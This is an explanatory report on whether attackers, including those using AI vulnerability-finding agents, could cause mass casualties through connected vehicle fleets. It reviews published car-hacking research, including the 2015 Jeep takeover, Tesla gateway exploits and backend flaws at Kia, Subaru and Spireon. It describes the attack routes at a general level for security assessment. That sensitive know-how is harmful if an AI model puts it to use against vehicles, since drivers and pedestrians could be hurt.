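# Could AI-enabled attackers cause mass casualties through connected vehicle fleets?

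## How connected fleets work and what a mass-casualty attack would require

A connected vehicle is a road vehicle with its own data link to outside servers, usually over the mobile network. A manufacturer can use that link to locate the vehicle, send it instructions and replace its software. Practically all new cars now have such a link, according to Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026), and many trucks and buses do too. A fleet is all the vehicles that one manufacturer, operator or service provider can reach through the same servers, and the largest fleets contain millions of vehicles. One break-in at those servers might reach the whole fleet, whereas an attacker had to approach older cars one by one to tamper with them.

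The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists 107 risks that experts from EU member states identified and scored for impact and likelihood. The group, which worked with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, names loss of life among the possible consequences of attacks on vehicle control systems. Fourteen risks scored "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. These scores are expert judgements, because there is no history of fleet attacks from which to calculate a rate. In a speech, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) congratulated the industry on having avoided major vehicle-related cyber incidents.

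Weak points in automotive software have meanwhile shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services around it, according to researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology (gHale, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, 2026). They analysed 413 vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone make a system do what its owner did not permit) that came to light between January 2022 and September 2024. More than a third lay in outside apps and services, almost three times the share in earlier studies, according to InternetUA's *Найрозумніші функції вашого автомобіля відкривають двері для хакерів* (2026). Part of the shift may reflect where people have been looking, since the figures cover only flaws that somebody looked for and reported. Many of the flaws are also minor. One, in a Škoda entertainment system, let someone already on the car's Wi-Fi network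 crash that system, which falls far short of controlling the car.

Artificial intelligence is the newer concern. Automated vulnerability discovery uses software to find vulnerabilities with little human work, and that software is now mostly AI models working as agents. In September 2026 the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, led by executives of Toyota, Honda and Nissan, warned that the most capable models had sharply increased the threat to vehicles. *L'IA sait maintenant trouver les failles de votre voiture* (Delorme, 2026) reports that Keiji Yamamoto of Toyota worried that outsiders could use such models to attack vehicles, and that developers who run a vehicle's code through one could expose its weaknesses, which makes the secrecy of the code a security matter in itself. The association has only begun to discuss what to do. *AI Excites and Scares Cybersecurity Professionals at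 WCX* (Mobility Engineering, 2026) reports that vehicle security specialists at a 2026 conference of the engineers' society SAE expected AI to make their jobs both easier and harder. These are concerns from people who know the industry, not measurements, and whether they are right depends on how vehicles and their servers work together.

### From a phone to a door lock

When an owner unlocks a parked car from a phone in another city, the app sends the request over the internet to the company's backend rather than directly to the car. The backend is the set of servers, accounts and web services through which the company manages its fleet. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, a typical backend includes a system that manages identities and access rights, a system that passes messages to and from vehicles, a stored copy of each vehicle's current state (a "digital twin"), and platforms for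 remote commands, diagnostics and software updates.

The identity system checks that the login is genuine and that the account has rights over this particular car. The second check is very important because the same servers hold the rights to every other car in the fleet. If both checks succeed, the backend creates an unlock instruction, and the message system sends it over the mobile network or holds it until the car is back in coverage.

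Data sent to the car arrives at the telematics unit, the control unit that holds the vehicle's mobile data connection. Electronic control units (ECUs) are the small computers that run a vehicle's functions, from windows to brakes. In the traditional layout, each does one job. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes how these units exchange messages over controller area network (CAN)-type networks, which are joined by a central gateway. The wiring and protocols together form the in-vehicle network.

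Engineers designed CAN in the 1980s for reliability among trusted parts. Every unit on a shared wire receives every message and acts on those whose label concerns it. A basic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so if the door locks and brakes shared one wire with the telematics unit, any unit on that wire could in principle imitate any other. Designers therefore divide the network into segments and separate them with a gateway that lets through only the messages its rules allow. The gateway passes the unlock message to the segment for doors, lights and windows, where a control unit runs the lock motor. A confirmation goes back the same way, the backend updates its record of the car, and the app shows the car as unlocked.

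Newer vehicles use the "zonal" layout that Sghaier and colleagues describe, in which a few powerful controllers each manage one physical area of the vehicle and exchange data with a central computer that coordinates functions across the whole car. This layout needs less wiring and makes the vehicle easier to update. It also makes protective measures easier to apply centrally, but functions that used to sit in separate boxes now share hardware, and the barrier between entertainment and driving depends more on software. Sghaier and colleagues single out the central computer's exposure for study because it communicates with the outside world through the telematics unit.

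The whole fleet shares the app's web services and the backend, so a mistake in either can affect every vehicle at once. The telematics unit and everything after it on this route belong to a single car. A mistake there may exist in every vehicle of the same model, but an attacker has to reach each one to exploit it.

### Remote commands and driving functions

A remote command is an instruction that the backend is designed to send to a vehicle. The NIS Cooperation Group lists the usual ones as lock and unlock, start and stop, and the control of charging. A driving function is steering, braking or propulsion while the vehicle is moving. No ordinary customer service needs to steer a moving car remotely, so the usual backend has no command for it. Steering and braking signals come from inside the vehicle, either from the driver or from onboard assistance systems. An intruder who gains full use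 of the backend's commands can send only the commands the manufacturer defined, and the most harmful of these is usually the one that stops the car from being used.

Immobilisation is the remote function closest to control of a moving car. Stellantis offers an anti-theft service that disables the engine once the car has stopped, and Nissan's blocks the next start, so neither cuts the power at speed. If the car itself enforces this limit, it still holds after attackers break into the manufacturer's servers, but it may fail if only the servers enforce it. The NIS Cooperation Group points out that manufacturers increasingly connect functions such as automated driving to other systems so that people can control and monitor them remotely, which brings remote access closer to control of a moving car.

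A Massachusetts law meant to help independent repair shops required carmakers to open their telematics systems to outsiders, including the ability to send commands. The US regulator, NHTSA (2023), warned 22 carmakers that such access could allow manipulation of steering, acceleration or braking, and that an attacker could target several vehicles at once. It called crashes, injuries or deaths "foreseeable outcomes". Later that year the agency dropped its view that the state law conflicted with federal law, but it remained concerned about safety-critical commands sent at scale. The letter is good evidence of how the regulator thinks about open access, but it includes no vehicle tests and concerns a kind of access that carmakers had resisted giving.

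Several barriers separate remote commands from driving functions, the most direct being the gateway. In the notice that accompanied its 2022 guidance, NHTSA advised manufacturers to limit connections between control units with a wireless link and those for braking, steering, propulsion and power. Popular Science's *US government updates cybersecurity recommendations for vehicles* gives the example of keeping messages to the parts that apply the brakes separate from general CAN traffic, so that a forged or repeated message elsewhere in the car has no effect on them. However, a gateway is itself a computer, so its software can have flaws and the manufacturer may need to change it.

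Code signing protects that software. Before a control unit installs a new program, it checks cryptographically that the program comes from the holder of a secret key and has not been altered since. An attacker who can send data to the car but lacks the key should be unable to replace the gateway's rules or the brake controller's program. The check cannot show that the software is harmless, so the protection depends on how well the manufacturer guards the key and the signing process, including for the over-the-air (OTA) updates that arrive through the data link.

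The last barrier to an attacker is the car's own physical or electronic safeguards. In most cars, the brake pedal still acts on the brakes through hydraulic pressure and a shaft still joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, so a driver keeps some control when the electronics fail. Some newer models replace these links with electronics and rely on duplicate circuits. Even in cars that keep the physical links, stability control can brake a single wheel and lane-keeping can turn the steering, though designers usually limit the force of lane-keeping so that a driver can override it. For the sensors behind driver assistance, the NIS Cooperation Group describes prescribed fallbacks in which the system drives in a reduced mode, hands control to the driver or shuts down.

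NHTSA's voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) assumes that an attacker may compromise some vehicle systems, and recommends designs that behave safely even after an attack succeeds. The European experts regard control systems as generally well protected, but note that researchers have occasionally reached them through other systems. The best-known case is a 2015 demonstration on a Jeep, after which the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. How often and how completely the separation between systems fails, and on how many vehicles, are empirical questions.

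### What counts as a mass-casualty attack

A mass-casualty attack here means a single deliberate attack that kills or injures dozens of people or more. This excludes software faults and server failures, even those that strand thousands of drivers, as well as separate thefts or crashes whose victims add up over the years. The victims can be inside or outside the vehicles, and the attack doesn't have to cause a crash. If an attacker disabled ambulances and people died as a result, those deaths would count too, although investigators would find them harder to attribute.

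The threshold is low compared with ordinary traffic deaths. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) reports that road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, or nearly 3,200 a day. At that rate, fifty people die about every 23 minutes, and even an attack that killed several thousand would add well under one per cent to the annual total. That percentage is a poor guide to how much such an attack would matter, because it would be deliberate, could concentrate its victims in one place and hour, and might be repeatable. The WHO data also suggest who would be at risk, since more than half of those killed on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and a car's airbags and crumple zones do little to protect them.

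### Four questions for reading the evidence

Most published work on vehicle security was not designed to measure casualties. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web portal wants the company to fix it, and a tester who stops a car on a track wants to know whether it is possible at all. To judge what any such result implies for mass harm, it helps to ask four things of it:

1. Did the attacker reach many vehicles?
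2. Did they reach driving functions?
3. Could it happen to many vehicles at about the same time?
4. Would it last until people were hurt, before the maker or the drivers could respond?

The number of vehicles reported for an attack may be the number on which someone tried it (often just one, owned by the researchers), the number that share the flaw (the figure a recall gives), or the number that a compromised account or server could communicate with. Only the last is a good measure of the attack's reach. It is most convincing when the company confirms it or when researchers show, with permission, that the same access works on cars that have nothing else in common.

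An attacker can reach many vehicles without being able to influence how they move. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* describes flaws, which the companies have since fixed, that exposed remote commands for door locks and engine start across two brands. For driving functions, the strongest evidence is a test on a complete, moving vehicle that records its speed and what the driver could still do. A test on a control unit removed from the car is weaker evidence because it leaves out the gateway and the other units that might reject a false message. The NIS Cooperation Group includes attacks that overheat batteries among its top risks. Fire needs separate treatment because a battery can burn in a parked car.

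The number of cars an attacker can affect at once may be smaller than the number that are vulnerable. Most private cars are parked at any given moment, some are out of coverage, and cars of one model may run different software versions. If an attacker needs a month to affect ten thousand cars, the maker has that month to notice the incidents. NHTSA has warned that unauthorised wireless access could spread rapidly to multiple vehicles where appropriate controls are missing. That warning is a reason to examine timing in every case, but it doesn't establish how quickly a particular attack would spread.

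A driver or an automatic fail-safe has only seconds to respond to an attack. A manufacturer that notices one can shut down a service, withdraw an account's rights or send out a repair. Carscoops rightly lists the ability to fix millions of cars overnight as an advantage of over-the-air updates, but that is far too slow for a car that is already braking without cause. The manufacturer can therefore shorten an attack and help prevent another, but the outcome of the first minute depends on the vehicle's own systems and its driver.

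A crash attack across a fleet would require the answer to all four questions to be yes for the same vehicles. If researchers in one study reach a million cars through a server and those in another reach the brakes of a different model, the two results do not show that an attacker could control the brakes of a million cars. A no to one of the questions is evidence of protection only if the researchers tried to go further and failed. Otherwise, they may have stopped for legal or safety reasons, or because they had made their point.

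### Private cars, commercial fleets and driverless taxis

What an attack would require also depends on the kind of fleet. Private cars form the largest fleets, and nearly every moving car has a driver who can brake, steer aside or switch off an assistance system. Drivers are an independent safeguard because attackers cannot control them through a data link. But drivers need time to recognise that something is wrong, and they can only use controls that still work. This safeguard weakens as automation increases. Systems at Level 2 of SAE's scale of driving automation need constant human supervision, whereas at Level 3 the person has to act only in specific situations and may be slower to do so.

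Trucks, buses and delivery vans also have drivers, usually trained ones, but the manufacturer is often not the only company with access to the vehicles. An operator may manage its vehicles through a service provider that also serves many other operators, so a single fleet, meaning the vehicles behind the same servers, can include several makes and hundreds of owners. These vehicles are heavier or carry more people than cars, and one full bus holds enough passengers to meet the definition of mass casualties. For buses, the kind of function an attacker can reach therefore matters more than the number of vehicles. According to Carscoops, the authorities in the Norwegian investigation of Chinese-built electric buses worried that a foreign actor could shut the buses down, not that anyone would drive them remotely.

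A Level 4 driverless taxi drives itself within set conditions, and its passengers take no part in the driving. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, written for a US Senate committee in 2026, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith takes the view that the companies that develop and deploy such vehicles are the ones operating them. He also warns that automated driving could leave the public more vulnerable to people who use cars and computers as weapons. Driverless fleets are still small next to those of the large carmakers, and the NIS Cooperation Group knew of no recorded attack aimed directly at the AI systems on board a vehicle. But the separation between outside servers and driving depends on different things in these fleets, because software always does the driving, the company supervises every vehicle centrally, and the vehicle usually responds to an emergency by stopping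 itself. The protection this gives depends on whether the vehicle can still stop itself when the main driving software, or the company's own servers, can no longer be trusted.

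## Tests on individual vehicles

The public evidence that an outsider can control a moving car comes from a small number of experiments. Typically, a few researchers bought or borrowed one or two vehicles, spent months looking for a way in, and told the maker what they had found. The experiments vary a lot in how close the researchers had to be to the car, which of its functions they reached, and how fast it was travelling, and headlines often leave these details out.

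### The university studies of 2010 and 2011

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a computer to the internal network (the CAN bus) of an ordinary saloon car. They could stop the engine and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. CAN messages carry no proof of their sender, so the brake controller acted on commands from the researchers' computer. Critics replied that anyone with physical access to the car could cut the brake lines instead, and the researchers accepted the point.

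A year later the same group looked for ways to break in without direct access to the car. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues examined a mid-priced saloon and found usable flaws in every type of connection they investigated, including mechanics' diagnostic tools, the CD player, Bluetooth and the telematics unit's mobile phone link. Bluetooth normally has a range of about ten metres, but the phone link worked at any distance. The flaws in that link were common ones, a memory-handling error and a faulty identity check. Once the researchers were running their own program on the telematics unit, they could send messages to the rest of the car as if they were still plugged in. In a mock theft, one of them disabled the car's security remotely, and an accomplice got in and drove it forwards and backwards.

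Almost all the flaws were in places where software from different companies connected. Carmakers bought control units as finished parts and often never saw the source code, so they had no good way to check whether two suppliers had made conflicting assumptions. For example, virtually all the popular telematics services in North America used the same modem software, but the fault was in the code that connected it to the other programs in this unit, so it was unclear how many other models had the same weakness. The researchers informed the industry and government, and wrote that many of the specific flaws already had fixes or soon would.

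### The Jeep on the highway

Carmakers continued to treat attacks that required physical access as less serious. When the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a cable, Toyota said its concern was wireless attacks from outside the vehicle and that it believed its systems were secure.

The pair then set out to do the same thing wirelessly. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) explain that they compared the network layouts of many models and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had many possible ways in, a simple internal layout and many computer-controlled functions, and because they could afford one. According to Fortune (2015), they had spent the past year working on internet-connected vehicles, and they could draw on their earlier work with other cars.

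The Cherokee's head unit, the computer behind the dashboard touchscreen, was connected to both of the car's CAN networks, including the one for brakes and steering. A second chip inside the head unit served as a gateway and kept the main computer from sending messages to those networks directly. But this chip accepted new software without checking where it came from, so the researchers could replace its program with their own. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubts that he and Valasek would have gone beyond showing that they could take over the head unit if the chip had checked.

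They demonstrated this on Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who had volunteered to drive the Jeep on a highway while they sat at a laptop about ten miles away. They turned up the fans and music, started the wipers, and then cut the transmission at 70 mph (about 113 km/h), slowing the Jeep to a crawl, according to Expert Reviews' *Hackers kill Jeep's brakes whilst it's driving*. PBS showed Greenberg pulling over as cars and lorries sped past. This is the clearest public case of someone remotely disabling a driving function at highway speed in ordinary traffic.

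The researchers could also interfere with the brakes and the steering, but only at low speed, and with the steering only in reverse. Both attacks relied on diagnostic functions meant for mechanics, and most control units ignore diagnostic requests once the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 mph. False collision-prevention messages had made the Prius brake, but when the Jeep received such messages, its brake controller detected the conflict with the genuine ones and switched collision prevention off.

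Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* describes a later test in which Miller and Valasek got past the low-speed limit and turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph. They had plugged their laptop into the car, so the test shows that a skilled person already inside the car's network could do this, but not that anyone could do it remotely.

### Recalling 1.4 million vehicles

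Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler about the first flaw in October 2014, and told it in May 2015 that attackers could reach the flaw over the mobile network. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before Wired published Greenberg's article, and announced a recall within days of the article. Sprint, the mobile operator, meanwhile blocked the connection the attack had used, which cut off the long-distance route for the whole fleet, including vehicles that still had the old software.

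Updating the vehicles took much longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) records that Fiat Chrysler had dealt with 537,305 of the 1.42 million vehicles, or 38 per cent, by its first report in October 2015. The share rose to 68 per cent in the January 2016 report and almost 99 per cent in July 2017, two years after the recall began. The quick protection was possible because the attack used a connection left open by mistake, which no customer needed. An operator could not so easily block traffic that also carried a service owners relied on.

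Accounts of the Jeep test give different numbers of vehicles. Valasek and Miller demonstrated physical control on the Cherokee they had bought. From repeated scans of the mobile network, they estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, using a method ecologists use to count wild animals. The recall was larger because it covered a range of vehicles with the same types of head unit, from Ram pickups to the Dodge Viper. Miller later wrote that the pair could have compromised any one of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room, but they never tried to control many at once.

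The US regulator looked for signs that anyone else had used the flaw. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) lists 30 complaints or field reports in which owners suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the Wired article. Most concerned radios, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported engine stalls and one reported sudden acceleration, but the investigators confirmed no hacking and recorded no crashes or injuries. The lack of confirmed hacking is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because Miller says the attack left almost no forensic traces. He and Valasek attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times, and the car never reported a problem to Chrysler.

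### Tesla and signed software

In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, took control of a Tesla Model S that it had not physically altered and applied the brakes from 12 miles away. The team could also disable the screens, move the seats and run the wipers, according to Autoblog (2016), and its director said that finding the flaws had taken many months. IBTimes UK's *Tesla hackers take remote control of door locks, lights and brakes* reports that, for the demonstration, the car first had to join a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. This matters for scale because the car had to come within range of the hotspot before the attack could begin, even though the laptop could be miles away.

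The Tesla had the same internal weakness that Miller and Valasek had found in the Jeep. A gateway separated the touchscreen computer from the brakes, but it did not verify new software, so the researchers could reprogram it. Tesla sent a fix to its cars over the air within ten days of receiving the report, and introduced code signing. Fiat Chrysler had taken nine months after the first warning to produce a patch, and then two years to install it in nearly all of its vehicles.

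Within a year of Tesla's move to signing, Keen Security Lab had broken into its cars again. Keen's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reports that the team went from remote entry to control of the CAN network and control units on cars with Tesla's latest software. The attack used several new zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities for which the maker has no fix when someone finds or uses them. In 2023 the French security company Synacktiv broke into the gateway of a Tesla Model 3 at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Signing is still of some use, since Keen needed several new flaws even though it already knew the car well. But a signature check is itself software, and it protects the car only as long as nobody finds a way around it.

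### How far the changes have spread

Miller argued in 2019 that carmakers could protect vehicles the way companies already protected their office networks, by leaving fewer connections open, dividing the network into separate parts, verifying software and watching for unusual activity. In a car, this means gateways, signed software and a monitor that detects abnormal messages on the car's network. A car that detected an attack could warn the driver and switch off the assistance features that are easiest to abuse.

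Miller could not say how many manufacturers had adopted these protections. Tesla had added signing to its gateway, but outsiders did not know which other companies had, how many of their control units checked signatures, or whether a gateway separated the head unit from the steering. He was also disappointed that so few people had followed up the Jeep work. He and Valasek had published more than 300 pages and all their tools, but in his view only Keen had produced anything similar. *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek, 2025) reviews the experiment and what has changed in the industry since. Both men were working for General Motors when they wrote it.

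A more recent test suggests that the changes have not reached every new model. WardsAuto reports that two researchers from PlaxidityX, a vehicle security company, examined an electric car just before it was due to go into production. They entered through its Wi-Fi, which had a weak default password. From there they reached the central gateway and replaced some of its programs with their own. They then gained access to safety-critical functions while the car was in motion and disrupted its operation so completely that it needed a full battery reset. The test took eight working days, compared with the many months Keen spent on the Model S.

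PlaxidityX sells security services to carmakers, so it has an interest in alarming results, and its report gives neither the make of the car nor its speed. The test was also part of the process meant to catch such flaws before customers drive the car. Even so, it was a full-vehicle test of a new design, and the researchers got through the gateway by replacing its software, as others had done with the Jeep and the Model S. PlaxidityX offers the plausible explanation that suppliers and carmakers often test control units one at a time, while some weaknesses appear only when the units work together. Checkoway and colleagues had found much the same problem in their 2011 car, where they traced most of the flaws to places where different companies' software met.

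### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Most of the latest academic work concerns the parts that connect a car to the outside world. For *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025) tested a 2024 Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck with a transmitter that imitated a mobile phone mast. They worked inside a shielded tent to avoid disturbing the public network. In 39 of 40 trials, the car's telematics unit connected to the false mast, usually within two or three seconds. It also revealed its permanent subscriber number, which someone could use to track the car.

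The false mast lacked a real operator's secret keys, so it could not complete the connection, but the telematics unit stayed on it and lost contact with Tesla's servers. While disconnected, the car could not receive software updates or remote unlock commands, and the driver saw no warning. The car did not reconnect during about 15 minutes with the transmitter on, or in the ten minutes after the researchers switched it off, and the link returned only when they restarted the vehicle.

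Bitsikas and colleagues did not try to reach the brakes or steering, and the cars moved only slowly and over short distances inside the tent. The transmitter had to be near the vehicle, but the tent measurements do not show how near it would have to be on a street. The result matters for mass harm mainly because a car that has lost its connection cannot receive an urgent fix from its maker, and its automatic crash notification may also fail. Tesla told the researchers that some of the problems might lie in components from its modem suppliers, Quectel and Qualcomm. Both suppliers acknowledged the findings and said they would investigate. If Tesla is right, other makers' cars could have the same weaknesses.

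The study with the most vehicles concerns KARR, an anti-theft unit that owners control from a phone over Bluetooth. Dealers in Southern California, not carmakers, have fitted it to many new cars since 2017. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, analysed six products of this general kind and found critical flaws in three, including KARR. All KARR units used the same secret key, so once the researchers had worked it out for one unit, they had it for all of them. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that the team identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles and later raised its estimate to 2.2 million.

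An attacker has to be within about five yards of the car. From there they can work the locks, sound the horn, flash the lights and prevent the engine from starting, but they can't stop an engine that is already running. The flaw exists in more vehicles than the Jeep recall covered, but an attacker would have to approach them one by one, and the likely crime is theft. The other three products had robust security, which suggests that the flaw comes from how some companies built their devices, not from Bluetooth control itself.

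The researchers told the maker of KARR about the flaw in January 2025. The company took some early measures but did not release the full fix until July 2026. Owners have to install it themselves through an app, and many do not know they have the device, because it stays active even if the buyer declined to pay for it. Removing the device means opening the dashboard and cutting wires that run into the ignition and the car's computers. Carmakers cannot deliver the fix through their own update systems, because the device is not part of the car as they built it.

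Shared software can also spread a flaw across brands. In July 2025, PCA Cyber Security disclosed four flaws in a Bluetooth software package that several carmakers use, and demonstrated them on entertainment systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda. The demonstrations did not extend to other vehicle systems. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run their own program on the entertainment system, with at most one action by the user, and might then obtain the car's location, cabin audio and stored contacts. The supplier had sent fixes to its customers in September 2024.

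Researchers find more flaws at contests. Pwn2Own Automotive pays them to demonstrate zero-days in entertainment systems, chargers and other vehicle equipment, and contestants reportedly demonstrated 76 in January 2026. Skilled teams competing for prizes can evidently still find many unknown flaws. The total is a poor measure of danger on the road, because a team can win by taking over a charger or a touchscreen without reaching the systems that control driving.

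None of these recent studies reached steering, braking or propulsion in a moving car. The researchers mostly did not attack the gateways, so this result does not show whether gateways have improved. The experiments that did attack the gateway, by Keen in 2017 and by PlaxidityX, both got through.

### From one vehicle to many

A successful test on a single car can establish that control is possible. After the Jeep demonstration, no manufacturer could reasonably maintain that wireless attackers had no way to reach driving functions. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that control is impossible, because another team with more time might succeed.

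It is harder to tell whether an attack works on other models. Checkoway and colleagues did not test this, but they noted that manufacturers like to build many models on a few common platforms, which should help an attacker. The Jeep recall supports their point, since the same head units were in pickups, sports cars and family saloons. However, Checkoway and colleagues also found that control units from different model years could do the same job with completely different code, because the manufacturer had changed supplier. Miller and Valasek had spent a year working out which messages controlled the Ford and the Toyota. They had to start again for the Jeep, and worked out only a few. A shared part may therefore give attackers a way into many models, but they have to work out how to control the brakes for each design. In 2015 this took experts months, which limited how many models any one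 team could attack.

There is very little evidence on attacking many vehicles at once. Checkoway and colleagues compromised two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to one command. For safety, the command only made the cars' audio systems chime. The test showed that distance does not prevent an attacker from coordinating cars that are already compromised. They considered terrorist attacks on large numbers of cars "highly speculative" because nobody had any experience of such attacks to reason from. The test did not establish whether an attacker could control thousands of moving cars at once, and no researcher could safely test that on public roads.

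These tests also do not measure how many people an attack would hurt. The one driver who lost power at highway speed in front of the press had volunteered, and he managed to pull over. An unprepared driver might do worse, and a sudden loss of power is a different emergency from a steering wheel that turns by itself.

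## Tests on manufacturers' and service providers' servers

The researchers who took control of the Jeep and the Tesla got in through an individual car. Others have started with the servers of manufacturers and service providers. They tested websites and apps, much as they might have tested a bank's, and then sent commands to a few cars to confirm their access. They did not need to take a car apart or learn the messages on its internal network.

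Most of the published work involves Sam Curry, an American security researcher, and a changing group of friends. According to Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, the work began in autumn 2022 with electric scooters on a university campus. The group was looking at the scooters' app when something they did turned on the horns and headlights of the whole fleet for 15 minutes. They then realised that nearly every car from the previous five years had similar remote functions. Over the next few months they found flaws at sixteen car brands and three companies that supply connected services.

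Some of these flaws exposed customer data or company systems, with no demonstrated access to cars. Toyota's exposed details of customers' loans. At BMW, the group could take over any employee's account and open the tools that dealers use, but it stopped there and reported the flaw. At Mercedes-Benz, it got into hundreds of internal applications, including one with instructions for writing software that communicates with customers' cars. Mercedes at first seemed to misunderstand how serious this was and asked for a further demonstration. Curry describes no commands to BMW or Mercedes cars, so it is unknown whether the group could have sent any.

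### Owners' apps and shared suppliers

The group did reach the cars of several other brands. The researchers could take over the account of an owner of a Hyundai, or of a Genesis, Hyundai's luxury brand, using only the owner's email address. The Record's *Researchers find bugs allowing access, remote control of cars* reports that this gave control of the locks, engine, horn, headlights and boot of certain cars made after 2012. For Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti, the researchers needed only the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is usually visible through the windscreen. In both cases, the servers treated information that identifies a car or its owner as proof of the right to control the car.

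One of the flaws affecting this second group of brands was in the connected-vehicle service of Sirius XM, a company better known for satellite radio. Autoblog (2022) lists eleven brands that used the service, including BMW, Toyota, Subaru and Land Rover, and notes that a single vulnerability could therefore give access to several car companies. However, the researchers reported sending commands only to cars from the four brands above. The companies had repaired the flaws before Curry published them.

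The largest fleet in this research belonged to Spireon, which makes vehicle tracking devices. Dealers, lenders and fleet operators use them to find a vehicle or stop it from starting. Curry's group gained administrator access to an estimated 15.5 million devices, most of them in vehicles, and 1.2 million user accounts. Some devices only reported their location, while others also let an administrator unlock the doors, start the engine or disable the starter.

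Spireon's customers included police and ambulance services in several large cities. Curry writes that an intruder could have disabled their vehicles' starters or sent their crews to false locations. To prove the access was real, the researchers had the system invite them to manage a randomly chosen fleet, which turned out to belong to a US police department. They could see where its cars were, but Curry does not report disabling any.

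Of the backend cases involving remote commands, this one is the most directly connected to loss of life, because the vehicles included ambulances. However, disabling a starter does not stop a running engine, and a crew would discover the problem when it next tried to start the vehicle. The harm would depend on how many vehicles in one area carried the device and how quickly the service could find replacements or restore the starters. Curry gives no figures for either. He reported the flaw at once but does not say how long Spireon took to fix it.

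Spireon's administrators could also change where a device obtained its software, so an intruder could have installed a different program on it. That is more serious than access to a fixed list of commands, because the new program could do things that are not on the list. The researchers did not test what an altered device could do to the vehicle.

Reviver, the third supplier, sells digital licence plates with their own mobile connection. Anyone with the access Curry's group obtained could have tracked every customer and marked any car as stolen, which changes the plate's display and alerts the authorities. Reviver fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the group's report.

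### Tools for dealers and staff

Companies have since had reason to guard their customer apps better, and Curry could not get around the checks in Subaru's app. But a carmaker's staff and dealers also need access to customers' cars to register new owners, help people who have locked themselves out and answer questions about faults. Their tools therefore usually give much wider access than an owner's app. Three of the best-documented cases since 2024 began with such tools.

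In June 2024, Curry and others found that they could log in to Kia's systems as a dealer with ordinary customer accounts. SecurityWeek reports that they could then look up an owner's personal details, make themselves the main account holder and send commands to the car. Curry's *Hacking Kia* describes a demonstration tool that needed only a licence plate and took about 30 seconds per car. The tool, which the researchers never released, worked on any Kia with the right hardware, even if the owner had never subscribed to the connected service.

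Curry's table of affected Kia models shows that what an intruder could do depended on the car. An intruder could locate every listed model from 2022 to 2025 and lock or unlock its doors, and could remotely start the engine on all but one. Some also allowed access to their cameras. Most of the 2018 models in the table revealed only their location or did not respond to any command. The table lists no steering or braking commands for any year.

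Kia was already among the brands with flaws in 2022, so whatever it repaired then did not prevent new flaws two years later. Large backends change constantly and include many separate services, so a repair to one service is little evidence that the others are secure.

In November 2024, with his mother's permission, Curry tried to hack the 2023 Subaru Impreza he had bought her. The customer app appeared secure, so he and Shubham Shah, an Australian web security researcher, looked for employee sites and found one for managing Subaru's connected service. The site's process for resetting staff passwords was weak, and its servers did not enforce the second login check. Within about a day, the two men had an employee's access to the system.

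According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, this access covered practically every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. An intruder who knew a customer's surname and postcode, or the car's licence plate, could start or stop the engine, lock or unlock the car and see where it was. They could also see everywhere it had been in the past year, to within five metres. The record for Curry's mother's car contained 1,600 locations.

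To check that no hidden safeguard would block a command, the researchers asked a friend whether they could try the attack on her car. She sent them her licence plate number, and they added themselves as an authorised user and unlocked the car. She received no message about either step. It is reasonable to infer access to a fleet across three countries from this small sample of two cars, because the friend's car had no link to Curry's account and the staff site could find other customers by the same search.

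Eaton Zveare, another security researcher, broke into a different manufacturer's dealer portal. Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars*, quoting a TechCrunch interview, reports that his account gave him access to more than 1,000 dealers across the United States. He told TechCrunch that he could pair any vehicle with a mobile account, which would let him unlock it through the app, and that he could track dealers' rental and courtesy cars in real time. Two simple flaws in how the portal checked identities made this possible, and the manufacturer fixed them in February 2025.

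### The login servers of two brands

The most recent case concerns the servers that determine who is a customer. In *Hacking Two Automakers* (2026), Shah and Curry explain that two car brands, which asked not to be named, used the same identity software for their apps, made by ForgeRock, now part of Ping Identity. ForgeRock tells companies in its guide to remove or protect the software's management console before putting the system into service. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* that the brands had left the console in place with its original password.

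Shah and Curry could use the login servers to create a valid session for any customer. If that customer had a connected car, the session gave them the same powers as the owner's app, including locating the car, locking and unlocking it, and starting and stopping the engine. The part of the backend that sends commands treated the session as the owner's own login, so they did not have to attack it separately.

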